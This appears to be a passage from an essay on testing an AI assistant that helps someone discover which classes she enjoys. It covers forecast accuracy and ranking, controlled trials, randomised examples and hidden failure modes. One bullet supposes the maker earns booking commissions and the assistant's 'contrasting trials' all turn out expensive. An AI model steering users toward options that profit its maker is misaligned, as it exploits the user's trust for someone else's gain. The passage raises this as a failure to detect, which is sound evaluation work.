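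But the average error can be misleading. If she had predicted 57.5 for all four classes in the first term, she would have been off by only 15 points on average, without knowing which she would prefer. Her forecasts should therefore also rank the classes correctly. At first, they ranked one of the six possible pairs correctly. If she gets five of six right at the end of the year, she has probably learned something about her tastes.

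She might have learned just as much by going to the same number of classes without the tool. A proper trial would compare people who used the tool with people who got a list of classes and the same free evenings.

A designer could also check whether people can describe what they have learned. The newcomer would say in a few sentences what she enjoys, and a stranger would use only that description to pick a class for her. If most users like the class chosen this way more than one picked at random, they are learning something they can use without the assistant, for example when a friend asks which class to book them as a birthday gift.

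The designer could vary the examples at random to find out whether the tool shapes tastes as well as revealing them. Half the users might see a crowded salsa class first and the other half a quiet one. If the two groups then want different things, the examples are creating some of the preferences, and the assistant should show everyone both classes.

Several other failures would be easy to miss:

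- The assistant asks about something she has never heard of, she says she doesn't mind, and it records this as a preference.
- She rates a class close to her forecast because she wants to have been right. Asking for forecasts before only some of the classes would show whether they affect the ratings.
- She already has varied tastes and knows what she wants this term, but the assistant keeps sending her to new classes.
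- The assistant's maker earns a commission on bookings, and the contrasting trials all turn out to be expensive.
- She gets tired of rating things and gives every class a 70. The assistant could then ask her one question a month, such as which class she would least like to give up.
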